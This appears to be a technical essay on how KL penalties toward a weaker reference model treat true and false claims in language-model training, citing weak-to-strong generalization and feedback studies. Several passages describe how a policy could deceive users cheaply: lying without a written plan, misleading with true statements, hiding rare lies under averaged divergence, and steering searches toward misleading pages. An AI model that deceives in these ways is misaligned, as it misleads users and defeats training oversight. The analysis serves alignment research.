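Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Penalizing this reasoning too has an advantage over penalizing the answer alone, because a written plan to deceive the user could incur a large penalty. An honest reference would rarely write such a plan. If the reference would write it once in ten thousand attempts, a policy that always writes it incurs a penalty of at least 9.2 nats.

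The penalty can be just as large for honest but unfamiliar reasoning. An argument for T might depend on a laboratory result that the reference never learned. If the reference would write that step once in ten thousand attempts, the step also adds at least 9.2 nats to the penalty, since the swap works for whole texts as well as for single claims. A policy that can lie without writing down a plan avoids the penalty on the plan, so training may favour lies with no visible planning. A policy that needs written steps to work out T cannot avoid the penalty on those steps. Developers might exclude the reasoning from the penalty. Ren and colleagues point out that some models' reasoning is censored or unavailable to outside evaluators.

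Telling the same lie across many prompts adds no extra penalty for consistency. Suppose the policy names the unrelated gene in 100 separate conversations, and the reference would do so with probability 0.001 in each. The reference answers each conversation separately, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The probability that the reference would name the gene all 100 times is 0.001^100, which gives a surprisal of 691 nats, exactly 100 times that of one such lie. The total would also be 691 nats for 100 unrelated truths that each had the same reference probability.

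Averaging divergence over prompts can hide a pattern of lies. If a policy always answers L on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference everywhere else, its average divergence is only about 0.007 nats. A developer who monitors only the average, or sets a limit on it, could easily miss the lies. With a fixed β, the policy still incurs the full penalty on the prompt where it lies, so averaging does not increase the net reward for lying there.

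The penalty is even weaker against deception by true statements. The misleading account of the genetic test consists of ordinary sentences that the reference might well generate, and leaving out the right gene adds almost nothing to the penalty. The policy could therefore incur a far smaller penalty for misleading the user in this way than for telling them the right answer.

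## References that do not know and references that are mistaken

The KL penalty for naming the right disease gene depends on what the reference has learned about the disease. One hypothetical reference learned the recent findings and gives the right gene (T) probability 0.7. A second learned nothing about the disease and gives each of 1,000 candidate genes probability 0.001. A third learned the old literature so thoroughly that it gives the textbook gene (F) probability 0.9 and T only 0.001.

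The table compares a policy that always names the right gene with a policy that always names the same wrong gene. The wrong gene is F for the mistaken reference and an unrelated gene for the other two references.

| State of the reference | Probability of the right gene | Probability of the wrong gene | Nats for always naming the right gene | Nats for always naming the wrong gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
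| Knows | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 6.91 |
| Ignorant | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Mistaken | 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.91 | 0.11 |

The penalty favours whichever answer is more probable under the reference, true or false, and the effect is about equally strong in both cases. At β = 0.05, a judge would have to give the wrong gene an extra 0.33 of reward to overcome the advantage the right gene gets from a reference that favours it. With the mistaken reference, the right gene would need an extra 0.34 to become more likely than the textbook gene.

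The ignorant reference gives T the same probability as each wrong gene, but there are 999 wrong genes. Suppose the judge gives T a reward of 1 and every other gene 0.9. At β = 0.05, the best policy names T 7.4 times as often as any one wrong gene, yet T still makes up less than 1 percent of its answers. For T to make up half of them, its reward must be 6.91β higher than that of each other gene. The mistaken reference requires the same margin if the judge gives all the wrong answers the same reward.

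An ignorant reference does less harm than a mistaken one when the judge can eliminate some candidates. Suppose the judge can rule out every gene except T and F but cannot choose between them. The best policy names each about half the time with the ignorant reference, but names F 900 times as often as T with the mistaken one.

Ignorance is also easier to detect than error. A developer who doesn't know the right gene can still see that an ignorant reference gives a different one in almost every sample. But when a reference gives the same gene in nine samples out of ten, the developer can't tell from the samples whether that gene is right.

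### The average charge for telling the truth

A single reference model will give high probability to the correct answer on some questions, spread its probability over many answers on others, and favor a wrong answer on a few. Developers train a policy on many questions with one β, so the average penalty across questions matters too.

Suppose every question has one right answer and the policy always gives it. The charge on each question is the surprisal of the right answer, so the average charge is

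$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where *y\*ₓ* is the right answer to question *x*. Statisticians call this quantity the *mean log loss* and use it to score forecasts. The average charge for telling the truth is therefore the score a statistician would give the reference itself, with a higher score meaning a worse forecaster.

Some questions have no single right answer. Suppose 80 percent of the people who carry the faulty gene fall ill, and someone asks whether a particular carrier will, with nothing else known about that person. A policy that matches the facts answers "yes" 80 percent of the time. If the reference answers "yes" half the time, its log loss is 0.69 nats, but even a perfect forecaster would have a log loss of 0.50 nats, because the outcome is uncertain. The policy pays only the difference, 0.19 nats. In general, a policy that matches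 the true distribution *q* pays

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\text{log loss of the reference}-\text{entropy of }q,$$

which is the reference's excess log loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, rely on the same identity to turn results about KL divergence into results about log loss, which they call cross-entropy.

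A low average charge can include a few very large ones. Suppose the reference gives the right answer probability 0.9 on 95 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the other five. The average charge is 0.45 nats, and the five questions account for more than three quarters of it. A reference that gave every right answer probability 0.64 would have the same average but no large charges. A developer therefore needs to see the charge on each question to tell whether the reference is mildly unsure of everything or badly wrong about a few things.

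The developer also can't calculate the average penalty on true claims from the log loss that model builders usually report, because log loss measures how well a model predicts text. A model could predict every word of the old genetics textbooks, and so have an excellent log loss on them, yet give the right gene almost no probability.

A reference is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often claims are true, so that claims it gives probability 0.9 are true 90 percent of the time. Such a reference still makes confident mistakes, but only as often as its probabilities imply, so its uncertainty determines the average penalty on true answers. Suppose that, on many questions, it gives one gene probability 0.9 and each of 100 others 0.001. The most probable gene is correct 90 percent of the time, and the penalty is then 0.11 nats. In the remaining 10 percent, the correct gene is one of the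 others, and the penalty is 6.91 nats. The average is 0.79 nats, which is the entropy of the reference's distribution over answers.

Good average calibration doesn't help much if the reference's mistakes cluster. A reference trained on text written before a discovery may be well calibrated on older questions but wrong about nearly everything the discovery changed. Those are also the questions where a newer model can add the most.

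### What a strong model gains by departing from a weak one

The average KL penalty also appears in research on weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers train a strong student model on a weaker teacher model's answers, and the student often becomes more accurate than the teacher. OpenAI researchers reported this effect in 2023. Theorists have since tried to work out how much the student can gain, and one of their answers involves the same divergence as the KL penalty.

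Mulgund and Pabbaraju consider a student that settles on the predictions closest to its teacher's among all those it is able to make. They measure closeness by KL(student‖teacher), with the student first, as the policy comes first in a KL penalty. They call the divergence that remains after training the *misfit*. The *gain* is the amount by which the student's log loss on the true answers is lower than the teacher's. Their theorem says that the gain is at least as large as the misfit:

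$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{teacher})-\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}).$$

All three divergences are averages over questions. If the teacher is the reference, the first term is the average charge for telling the truth.

The theorem holds under two conditions, *realizability* and *convexity*. Realizability means that the student could learn to predict the true answers. Convexity means that if the student could learn either of two sets of predictions, it could also learn any blend of them.

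Suppose a question about carriers of the faulty gene is worded in two ways. The true answer to both is 80 percent, but the teacher gives 50 percent for one wording and 90 percent for the other. The student treats the wordings as equivalent, so it can only give one figure for both. The figure closest to the teacher's two answers, as measured by the KL penalty, is 75 percent. The student gets close to the true figure without being given it because it can't copy the teacher's inconsistency, and this is the source of the gain.

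The numbers match the theorem exactly. The teacher's average divergence from the truth is 0.119 nats and the student's is 0.007, so the gain is 0.112 nats, the same as the misfit. The gain and misfit are equal here because the student can choose any single percentage. When its choices are more restricted, the gain can exceed the misfit.

The gain depends on the student being unable to reproduce the teacher's errors. A student that could give a different figure for each wording would copy both answers and gain nothing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju make the same point about any teacher whose predictions the student can reproduce. A large language model can imitate a smaller one's mistakes quite well, so weak supervision will probably work less well in practice than in this example.

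*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the same inequality. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to numerical predictions and relaxes realizability, the assumption that the student can match the truth exactly. If the student's best possible predictions miss the truth by a small divergence ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of ε. Training on a limited sample weakens it further.

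Convexity is harder to defend. Even a standard classifier on top of a fixed network violates it, because blending two such classifiers generally gives predictions that no single one could make. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted blend of *k* classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√*k*. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both conditions and write out the remaining term. It is the product of the student's distance from the truth and its distance from an average of all the teachers that could have produced it. When the student matches this average, the term vanishes and the gain equals the misfit. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student matches the average in one linear regression problem with squared error, but they only conjecture something similar for divergences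 like KL.

### How the theorem fares in experiments

On artificial data, Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that gain and misfit were nearly equal. They then used the smallest GPT-2 model to teach three larger ones on four text-classification datasets, including science questions and product reviews, training only the final layer. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. They argue that this was mainly because realizability failed, since even students trained on the true answers still had a noticeable test loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on them, the gain matched the misfit much more closely. The experiment supports a link between disagreement and improvement, but a developer could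 not infer the size of the improvement from the misfit.

A strong model can lose its advantage if training pushes it hard enough toward a weaker one. In their analysis of the limits of weak-to-strong training, Yao and colleagues had GPT-2 models judge which of two replies was less harmful. The smallest model reached 90.95 percent accuracy after training on correct labels. The much larger GPT-2-XL then trained on the smallest model's answers, and after enough passes through the data, its accuracy fell below its teacher's. The experiment measured the divergence with the teacher as the first argument, so it does not directly test a KL penalty.

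To reduce some of a weak teacher's errors, Xu and colleagues trained several weak teachers on separate portions of the data and averaged their predictions. Students of the averaged teachers had a lower test loss than students of single teachers. Averaging references might similarly reduce the KL penalty on true claims to which one reference assigns low probability by chance. It would do little to reduce the penalty on the claim about the disease gene if every reference had been trained on the same textbooks.

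They also compared the usual training loss with a reversed version that puts the student first. The reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs of models on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, but for only one pair of six on a dataset about harmlessness alone. The reversed loss leaves out the entropy term that a KL penalty includes, so the comparison doesn't settle which direction is better for a penalty.

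### A cap on the divergence does not cap the gain

Because the theorem says that the gain is *at least* the misfit, a developer might read it backwards and conclude that a policy held within 0.37 nats of its reference can improve on the reference by at most 0.37 nats. That is a mistake. Yao and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain in their comparison of the two directions of KL. For a question with one right answer, it reduces to

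$$\text{gain}=\ln\frac{s}{p},$$

where *p* is the reference's probability for the right answer and *s* is the policy's. The policy that raises T from 0.001 to 0.1 at a cost of 0.37 nats therefore gains 4.61 nats, more than twelve times what it pays.

Yao and colleagues prove that the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the divergence, but for improbable truths the constant has to be so large that the limit rules out very little. Making a right answer ten times as likely always yields a gain of 2.30 nats, while the divergence shrinks almost in proportion to *p*, the probability the reference gives that answer. If *p* is 0.001, the constant must be at least 19. If *p* is one in a million, it must be more than 600.

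The theorem also leaves out the reward. Its student moves away from the teacher only because it cannot copy the teacher exactly, while a policy in reinforcement learning moves away because the judge pays it to. For the best policy under a KL penalty, a relation between gain and divergence follows from the formula of Yao and colleagues and the one that Korbak and colleagues give for that policy, π\*. The logarithm of π\*/π_ref is the reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging it over the true answers gives the gain, and averaging it over the policy's own answers gives the divergence. The constant is the same in both averages, so subtracting one from the other leaves

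$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\bar r_{\text{truth}}-\bar r_{\pi^*}}{\beta}.$$

Here r̄_truth is the average reward for always telling the truth, and r̄_π\* is the policy's average reward. If r̄_truth is at least as large as r̄_π\*, the gain is at least the divergence, and this bound doesn't require convexity. If the judge rewards falsehoods more than the truth, the gain can be negative.

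Both cases occur in the original gene example, where the reference gives F probability 0.2 and T 0.001. With β = 0.05 and a judge who rewards T with 1, F with 0.9 and everything else with 0, the best policy diverges from the reference by 1.64 nats, and its log loss on T, the right gene, improves by 3.57 nats. If the judge swaps the rewards for T and F, the best policy diverges by almost as much, 1.61 nats, but its log loss on T gets worse by 0.39 nats. A developer could hardly tell from the divergence alone which judge was used in training.

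A gain in log loss can also make little difference to the user. The policy that gained 3.57 nats still names the textbook gene 96 percent of the time. Mulgund and Pabbaraju caution that their theorem guarantees an improvement in loss but not in accuracy.

### Truths that models of human knowledge found improbable

The improbable truths so far have had invented probabilities, and measured ones are hard to find. The best-known measured example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move.

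The figure presumably came from a network that imitates human players. Silver (2016) describes one such network, trained to predict expert moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the program first learned from expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. A network trained only on the human games is a natural example of a weaker reference.

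The human-play network gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 9.21 nats. If AlphaGo had trained with a KL penalty toward that network at β = 0.05, always playing the move in that position would have reduced the reward by 0.46, nearly half the value of a win if a win earns 1. More than 300 of the board's 361 points were still open, and most of the other moves were presumably at least as improbable, so the penalty would also have discouraged many terrible moves.

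Lee played a comparable move himself, the 78th of the fourth game. Google also put it at 1 in 10,000, and it led to his only win of the match. So a model of typical human play can assign as low a probability to a strong human's best idea as to a machine's. Neither move is strictly a true claim, though. Winning is good evidence that a move was strong, but it doesn't prove that the move was the best available.

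Common misconceptions are closer to the disease gene example, because a model that learns from human text can learn the misconceptions too. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Within most model families, the larger models did worse, which suggests that they had become better at reproducing what people write. Those models are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a reference that a developer would choose today.

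Even for the old models, we cannot tell from a false answer how improbable the model found the true one. A model that usually repeats a misconception might give the correct answer a probability of 0.4, for a penalty of 0.92 nats, or 0.0004, for a penalty of 7.8 nats. We also cannot use these questions to estimate how often models are mistaken in general, because Lin and her co-workers chose them to elicit false answers from models.

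Mathematics offers claims whose truth is easier to settle. Mathematicians can check the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but nobody appears to have published the probability that an older model gives to the conjecture being false. If that model reflected the confidence of a mathematician who was 95 percent sure of the conjecture, the penalty for saying that it is false would be 3.0 nats. At 99.9 percent, the penalty would be 6.91 nats. The older model might instead answer, most of the time, that the question is open. That was correct when its training data ended, so the reference would be out of date more than mistaken.

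*Inside-Out* gives a rough idea of how common improbable truths are among ordinary facts. For 9 percent of its questions, the classifier recognized the right answer but the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. An answer with probability 0.003 would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about 5 percent of the time, so most of those right answers probably had a surprisal above 5.8 nats. The true share of such questions may be higher, because the 9 percent leaves out right answers that the classifier also failed to rank first. However, the questions asked for specific facts about people and works, many of them obscure, so the rate could be much lower for the questions that users usually ask.

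A KL penalty can fall mostly on true claims even when most claims that the reference finds improbable are false. Of the claims that a calibrated reference gives probability 0.001, only one in 1,000 is true. But training does not pick claims at random. Suppose it reinforces only claims that pass a check, and that every true claim passes. If 1 percent of the false ones also pass, about 9 percent of the reinforced claims are true. If only one false claim in 10,000 passes, about 91 percent are true, so the penalty falls mostly on true claims.

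## Whether arguments and evidence lower the charge

A weaker model can sometimes follow an argument that it would never have produced. An older model might give almost no probability to the bare statement that Erdős's conjecture is false, but a high probability to the same statement when the disproof comes first. A policy could then avoid most of the KL penalty on an improbable truth by explaining it first. The penalty would fall mainly on claims without good support, as a developer would want.

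The objection that arguments and evidence lower the penalty is the most serious so far, and it is partly right. An argument can lower the KL penalty on its conclusion by making that conclusion more probable under the weaker model, but the penalty also applies to the argument if the policy writes it.

### Sentences and claims

A claim's probability is the total over all its wordings, so a single sentence can look far less probable than the claim it expresses. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a language model also gives probability to "Bathtub", an equally good but unlisted answer. Similarly, GPT-3 can rank "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but rank "Canada"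 higher when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

One correction divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on one set of school science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on another. The corrected score, like the raw probability, is therefore not a reliable measure of what a model finds plausible.

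In the gene example, suppose the reference's probability of 0.001 for the right gene (T) is spread over three sentences, with probabilities 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. A policy that always uses the rarest sentence diverges from the reference by 9.21 nats. One that always uses the commonest diverges by 7.42 nats. If the policy uses all three in the reference's own proportions, the divergence is 6.91 nats, the surprisal of the claim. The general rule is

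$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{texts})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{claims})+\text{average }\mathrm{KL}(\text{wordings given the claim}).$$

The last term is never negative, so the divergence over claims never exceeds the divergence over full texts. The same inequality holds for any other summary of a text, such as its topic or tone.

A developer can't list every wording of T but can still put limits on the charge for it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses a similar method for multiple-choice tests. Competition between wordings cannot change a model's choice there if all strings other than the listed answers have less total probability than the gap between the two leading answers. Suppose a developer finds one sentence for T with probability 0.0006 and has not checked whether other texts, with a total probability of 0.05, also state T. The surprisal of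 T then lies between 2.98 and 7.42 nats, a range too wide to settle whether the model finds T improbable.

### Arguments that the policy writes

An argument does more than reword a claim. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the reference may find T far more probable at the end of an argument than at the start. Suppose the case for T turns on one decisive step, which the reference would write with probability 0.0008. After reading that step, the reference gives T probability 0.9. The *chain rule* of probability says that the probability of the whole text is the product of the two, so their surprisals add:

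$$\ln\frac{1}{0.0008}+\ln\frac{1}{0.9}=7.13+0.11=7.24\text{ nats}.$$

The conclusion now adds almost nothing to the charge, but the total is slightly higher than the 6.91 nats for a conclusion that the reference reaches 0.1 percent of the time. That 0.1 percent covers every way the reference can arrive at T, and this argument is only one of them, with a probability of 0.0008 × 0.9, or 0.00072. A text that contains both the argument and T can't be more probable than T, so no argument the policy writes can bring the total charge below 6.91 nats.

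The objection holds when the comparison is with bare assertion. All the other routes to T, including stating it with no explanation, share the remaining probability of 0.00028, so a policy that always takes one of them is charged at least 8.18 nats. Writing the argument lowers the charge by at least 0.94 nats. Most of the remaining charge moves from the answer to the decisive step, where a developer who looked only at the charge on the final answer would miss it.

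Breaking the decisive step into smaller ones doesn't lower the penalty. If the policy replaces it with ten steps, each of which the reference would write half the time, together they add 6.93 nats, even though no single log-ratio would look surprising.

How much the reference charges for T therefore depends on how often it finds the argument for itself. Its probability for T is an average over all the reasoning *z* that it might write before answering the question *x*:

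$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid x,z)\big].$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, apply the same identity to the model being trained. They reward each piece of reasoning with the probability that the model then gives the known answer. When only one string counts as correct, this reward equals, on average, a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else.

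The identity also shows two ways a developer could mismeasure the charge. One is to make the older model answer without reasoning, which overstates the charge. The model might then give T a probability of only 0.001. But if it writes the decisive step 30 percent of the time when allowed to reason, and gives T a probability of 0.9 after that step, its true probability for T is at least 0.27 and the charge is at most 1.31 nats. The other is to show the older model the newer model's reasoning and record the resulting 0.9, which understates the charge because it ignores how rarely the older model would have written that reasoning itself.

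### Evidence that comes from outside

Suppose instead that the policy searches a database, and the database returns the laboratory result that settles the question. Write *q* for the search request and *e* for the evidence that comes back. The log-ratio for the whole exchange is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(q)\,P(e\mid q)\,\pi(T\mid q,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)\,P(e\mid q)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid q,e)}.$$

The database returns *e* with the same probability whichever model sent the request, so *P*(*e* | *q*) cancels. Training code that follows this formula therefore leaves the tool's output out of the penalty. Removing the penalty from chosen tokens that the policy writes itself, by contrast, changes the objective. If the reference gives T probability 0.9 after reading *e*, always concluding T incurs a penalty of 0.11 nats instead of 6.91.

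The penalty also applies to the tokens that request the tool. If the reference would make the same search half the time, the request adds 0.69 nats, for a total of 0.80. If the reference would make it once in a thousand attempts, perhaps because its training text contains few such searches, the total is 7.01 nats and the evidence has not lowered the penalty. A developer who wants the policy to state improbable truths with little penalty therefore needs a reference that readily uses tools, or a system that runs the search without a request.

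The penalty also exempts a document that a user pastes into the prompt and an argument that a separate model writes in a debate. When a single policy argues both sides of a debate and the penalty covers both, the decisive step adds the same 7.13 nats to the penalty whichever side writes it.

Evidence that incurs no penalty can also lower the penalty for falsehoods. The policy chooses what to search for, and a request for standard textbooks on the disease would return pages that name the textbook gene (F). Because the request would look ordinary and the conclusion would follow from the pages, the policy could deceive a user with very little penalty, even if every page it quoted was real.

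### When an argument separates truths from lies

So far the decisive step has lowered the charge for stating T afterwards. Such a step could do the same for a lie. Suppose the policy wants to name the unrelated gene (L) and writes a flawed argument for it, with a key step that the reference would also write with probability 0.0008. If the reference can spot the flaw, it might give L a probability of only 0.01 afterwards. The total charge for the lie is then 7.13 + 4.61 = 11.74 nats, against 7.24 for the truth. At β = 0.05, the difference of 4.50 nats is worth 0.22 reward units. The penalty can therefore favour the truth when the reference can check arguments, which it could not do when both genes had the same probability of 0.001.

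When the policy writes the arguments, T has an advantage over L only if the judge withholds the reward from unsupported answers. Otherwise the policy can skip the flawed argument and assert L in whatever way the reference model most often does, for a penalty of 6.91 nats, which is also the minimum for T. The advantage is more robust when the arguments come from outside. The penalty is then 0.11 nats for T after a sound argument and 4.61 nats for L after a flawed one.

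If the reference gives a true conclusion probability *a* after a sound argument and a false conclusion probability *b* after a flawed one, the true conclusion gains an advantage of ln(*a*/*b*) nats. This helps improbable truths only if the reference is better at checking arguments than at discovering them. If it could easily discover the argument for T, it would not have found T improbable, and if it could not check the argument, reading it would not help. In mathematics, checking an argument is often much easier than discovering it. Claims that rest on experiments are harder to check, because a model can't tell from a report alone whether anyone obtained the result.

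Research on verifiers, programs or models that check reasoning, gives precise versions of this condition. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a *trustable verifier* as one that, on most problems, accepts all the correct solutions in a trusted set and never accepts a faulty one. It proves that such verifiers can be learned when the number of possible reasoning steps is finite. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes completeness mistakes, in which a verifier rejects good reasoning, from soundness mistakes, in which it accepts bad reasoning. In its step-by-step method, a completeness mistake can lead only to an answer of "I don't know", while a soundness mistake can lead to a wrong solution. For a KL penalty, the corresponding failures are a low *a*, which keeps the penalty on the truth high, and a high *b*, which reduces the penalty on the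 lie.

An ordinary language model is not a reliable verifier, and its training on human text is a specific reason to worry about *b*. After a page arguing for the unrelated gene, the most likely next sentence names that gene, since people who write such pages usually believe their conclusions. A high probability for the conclusion may therefore show only that the text is coherent. A reference model trained further as a critical assistant might do better, but a developer would have to test it on flawed arguments to find out.

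### How far sound reasoning raises the right answer

No published experiment appears to measure the KL penalty on a true claim to which a weaker reference model assigns low probability, before and after giving that model a complete argument for the claim. Several experiments come close to testing one part of this question.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, used a model's probability for a known answer as a reward for the reasoning that came before it. To test the reward, they collected eight solutions per question from another model and had people mark each right or wrong. They kept 50 questions from each of two datasets, choosing only questions that had both right and wrong solutions. They then replaced each solution's final answer with the correct one and recorded the average probability that a scoring model gave to that answer's tokens.

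These scores separated good solutions from bad ones better than a verifier trained for the purpose. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the verifier reached 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, beat it on both. So a fairly weak model can give the right answer more probability after good reasoning than after bad reasoning.

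This is evidence for a high *a*, but not much evidence about *b*, because a model that followed every argument to its conclusion, sound or not, would also pass the test. It would give the right answer a high probability when the reasoning led there and a low one when it didn't. To measure checking, researchers would need to record the probability of the *wrong* answer after an argument for it.

Averaging the token probabilities also hides how much a KL penalty charges. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.54, but the answer's surprisal is 5.07 nats. Yu, Ji and colleagues averaged the probabilities because multiplying them made a much worse reward. Accuracy on a test of applying theorems was 33.5 percent with multiplication and 55.4 percent with averaging. A KL penalty depends on the product of the probabilities, so one improbable token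 can dominate it.

Zhou and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to produce reasoning that makes the right answer more probable. Their method raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3 to 46.9 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, about the same as training with a separate verifier. They used no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show how large a penalty that reasoning would have incurred under a reference model.

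Results from the closest direct test are less encouraging. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) selected mathematics problems that each of ten open models solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave each model the first 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's correct reasoning and let it continue. Solve rates ranged from 3.0 to 9.2 percent on the problems that were hard for all ten models, and from 19.7 to 35.0 percent on each model's own set of hard problems. Rates were higher for coding, at 21 to 47 percent on the shared problems for the seven models tested.

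Some of these successes needed little reasoning, because on average 18.6 percent of the partial solutions for mathematics already contained the right answer. Even when the answer was there, the weaker models often rejected it and continued with wrong reasoning. Getting help from the model that had produced their training examples made no difference.

If 9.2 percent were the probability of T after an outside argument, the charge for the conclusion would be 2.39 nats instead of 0.11. The comparison is rough because a model that has only part of a solution must still find the rest, so a complete argument would presumably help more. But the selection rule allowed problems with a solve rate of one in eight, so even the low figures may overstate what the help added.

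When Li and Goyal used reinforcement learning to train two small models on mathematics problems, the models' use of correct guidance improved by 8.3 to 8.7 percentage points. A developer could train a reference model this way before freezing it, though the extra training might also change the qualities that made the older model trustworthy.

### How far models resist correction

A correction is a short argument against the model's current answer, so experiments on feedback bear on the same question. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on their wrong answers. The best feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the correct answer, and a filter removed that answer from the feedback. Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then stalled. On a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent below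 what they would have achieved by using all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 percent.

The researchers had another model classify the remaining errors from two versions of Claude 3.7. Depending on the dataset, 62.8 to 100 percent were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. In the most relevant task, models had to multiply ordinary numbers by the rules of base 16, which contradict the arithmetic they had learned. No model exceeded 20 percent accuracy after ten rounds of feedback. Part of that failure came from poor feedback, because the model giving it also struggled with the rules.

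Smaller models may be more open to correction than these results suggest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared attempts to repair faulty responses with and without feedback. On artificially damaged responses, feedback raised a small model's success rate from 42.7 to 77.9 percent and a large model's from 86.3 to 95.6 percent. On natural data, the rates rose from 26 to 53 percent and from 70 to 89 percent. This is encouraging for a weaker reference model, but the small model already repaired about a quarter of the natural cases without feedback, and an improbable truth starts from a much lower probability.

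The main risk with outside evidence may be that models resist it too little. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 factual questions, first from memory and then with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The models are now old, but the experiment measures both too little resistance and too much. The last column below gives ln(*a*/*b*), treating the shares *a* and *b* as if they were a reference model's probabilities for a true and a false claim.

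| Model | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Advantage for the truth, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 0.30 |

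With any of the six models as the reference, a well-documented true claim would incur a penalty of only 0.10 to 0.23 nats. But a false claim supported by a document would incur only 0.47 to 1.16 nats. At β = 0.05, the true claim's advantage is at most about 0.05 reward units, so a judge's slight preference for the false claim would cancel it. The documents mostly supplied facts without arguments, which left the models little to check. A reference model might distinguish better between two proofs.

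Models followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability of a model's first answer, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. On that trend, a reference model that gives the textbook gene probability 0.9 would accept a correction 7 to 32 points less often than one that gives it 0.2. Jiang and colleagues found no such link to confidence. The two findings need not conflict, because their main test used multiplication, where a model that accepts it was wrong must still work out the right number.

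The distance between the document's answer and the model's own also mattered. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the document's answer when that was the correct dose of 30 mg or a false one of 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3 or 300 mg. This tendency protects against absurd errors, but it would also work against a true discovery that departs sharply from what the reference model learned.

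Making a model more sceptical of documents tends to make it ignore more correct ones as well as more wrong ones. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusts for the usual range of each, and keeps the more confident answer. For GPT-4o, errors from following wrong documents fell by about two thirds, while errors from ignoring correct ones rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent because the test contained many wrong documents. In a database with few errors, the same rule could cause more errors than it prevents.

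### Reasoning that leaves little to check

A reference model that checks arguments well doesn't help if the policy leaves out the steps that matter. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct final answers. They removed the answer from the model's written reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini reached the same answer whether or not it saw the question, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

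Training made the reasoning less sufficient in 17 of the 40 tasks. In 19 tasks it made the reasoning less important to the model's own answer, which was tested by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changed. On many tasks the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures improved reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The tasks were mostly puzzles that a model can learn to solve without writing out the steps, so the problem may be smaller for hard research questions.

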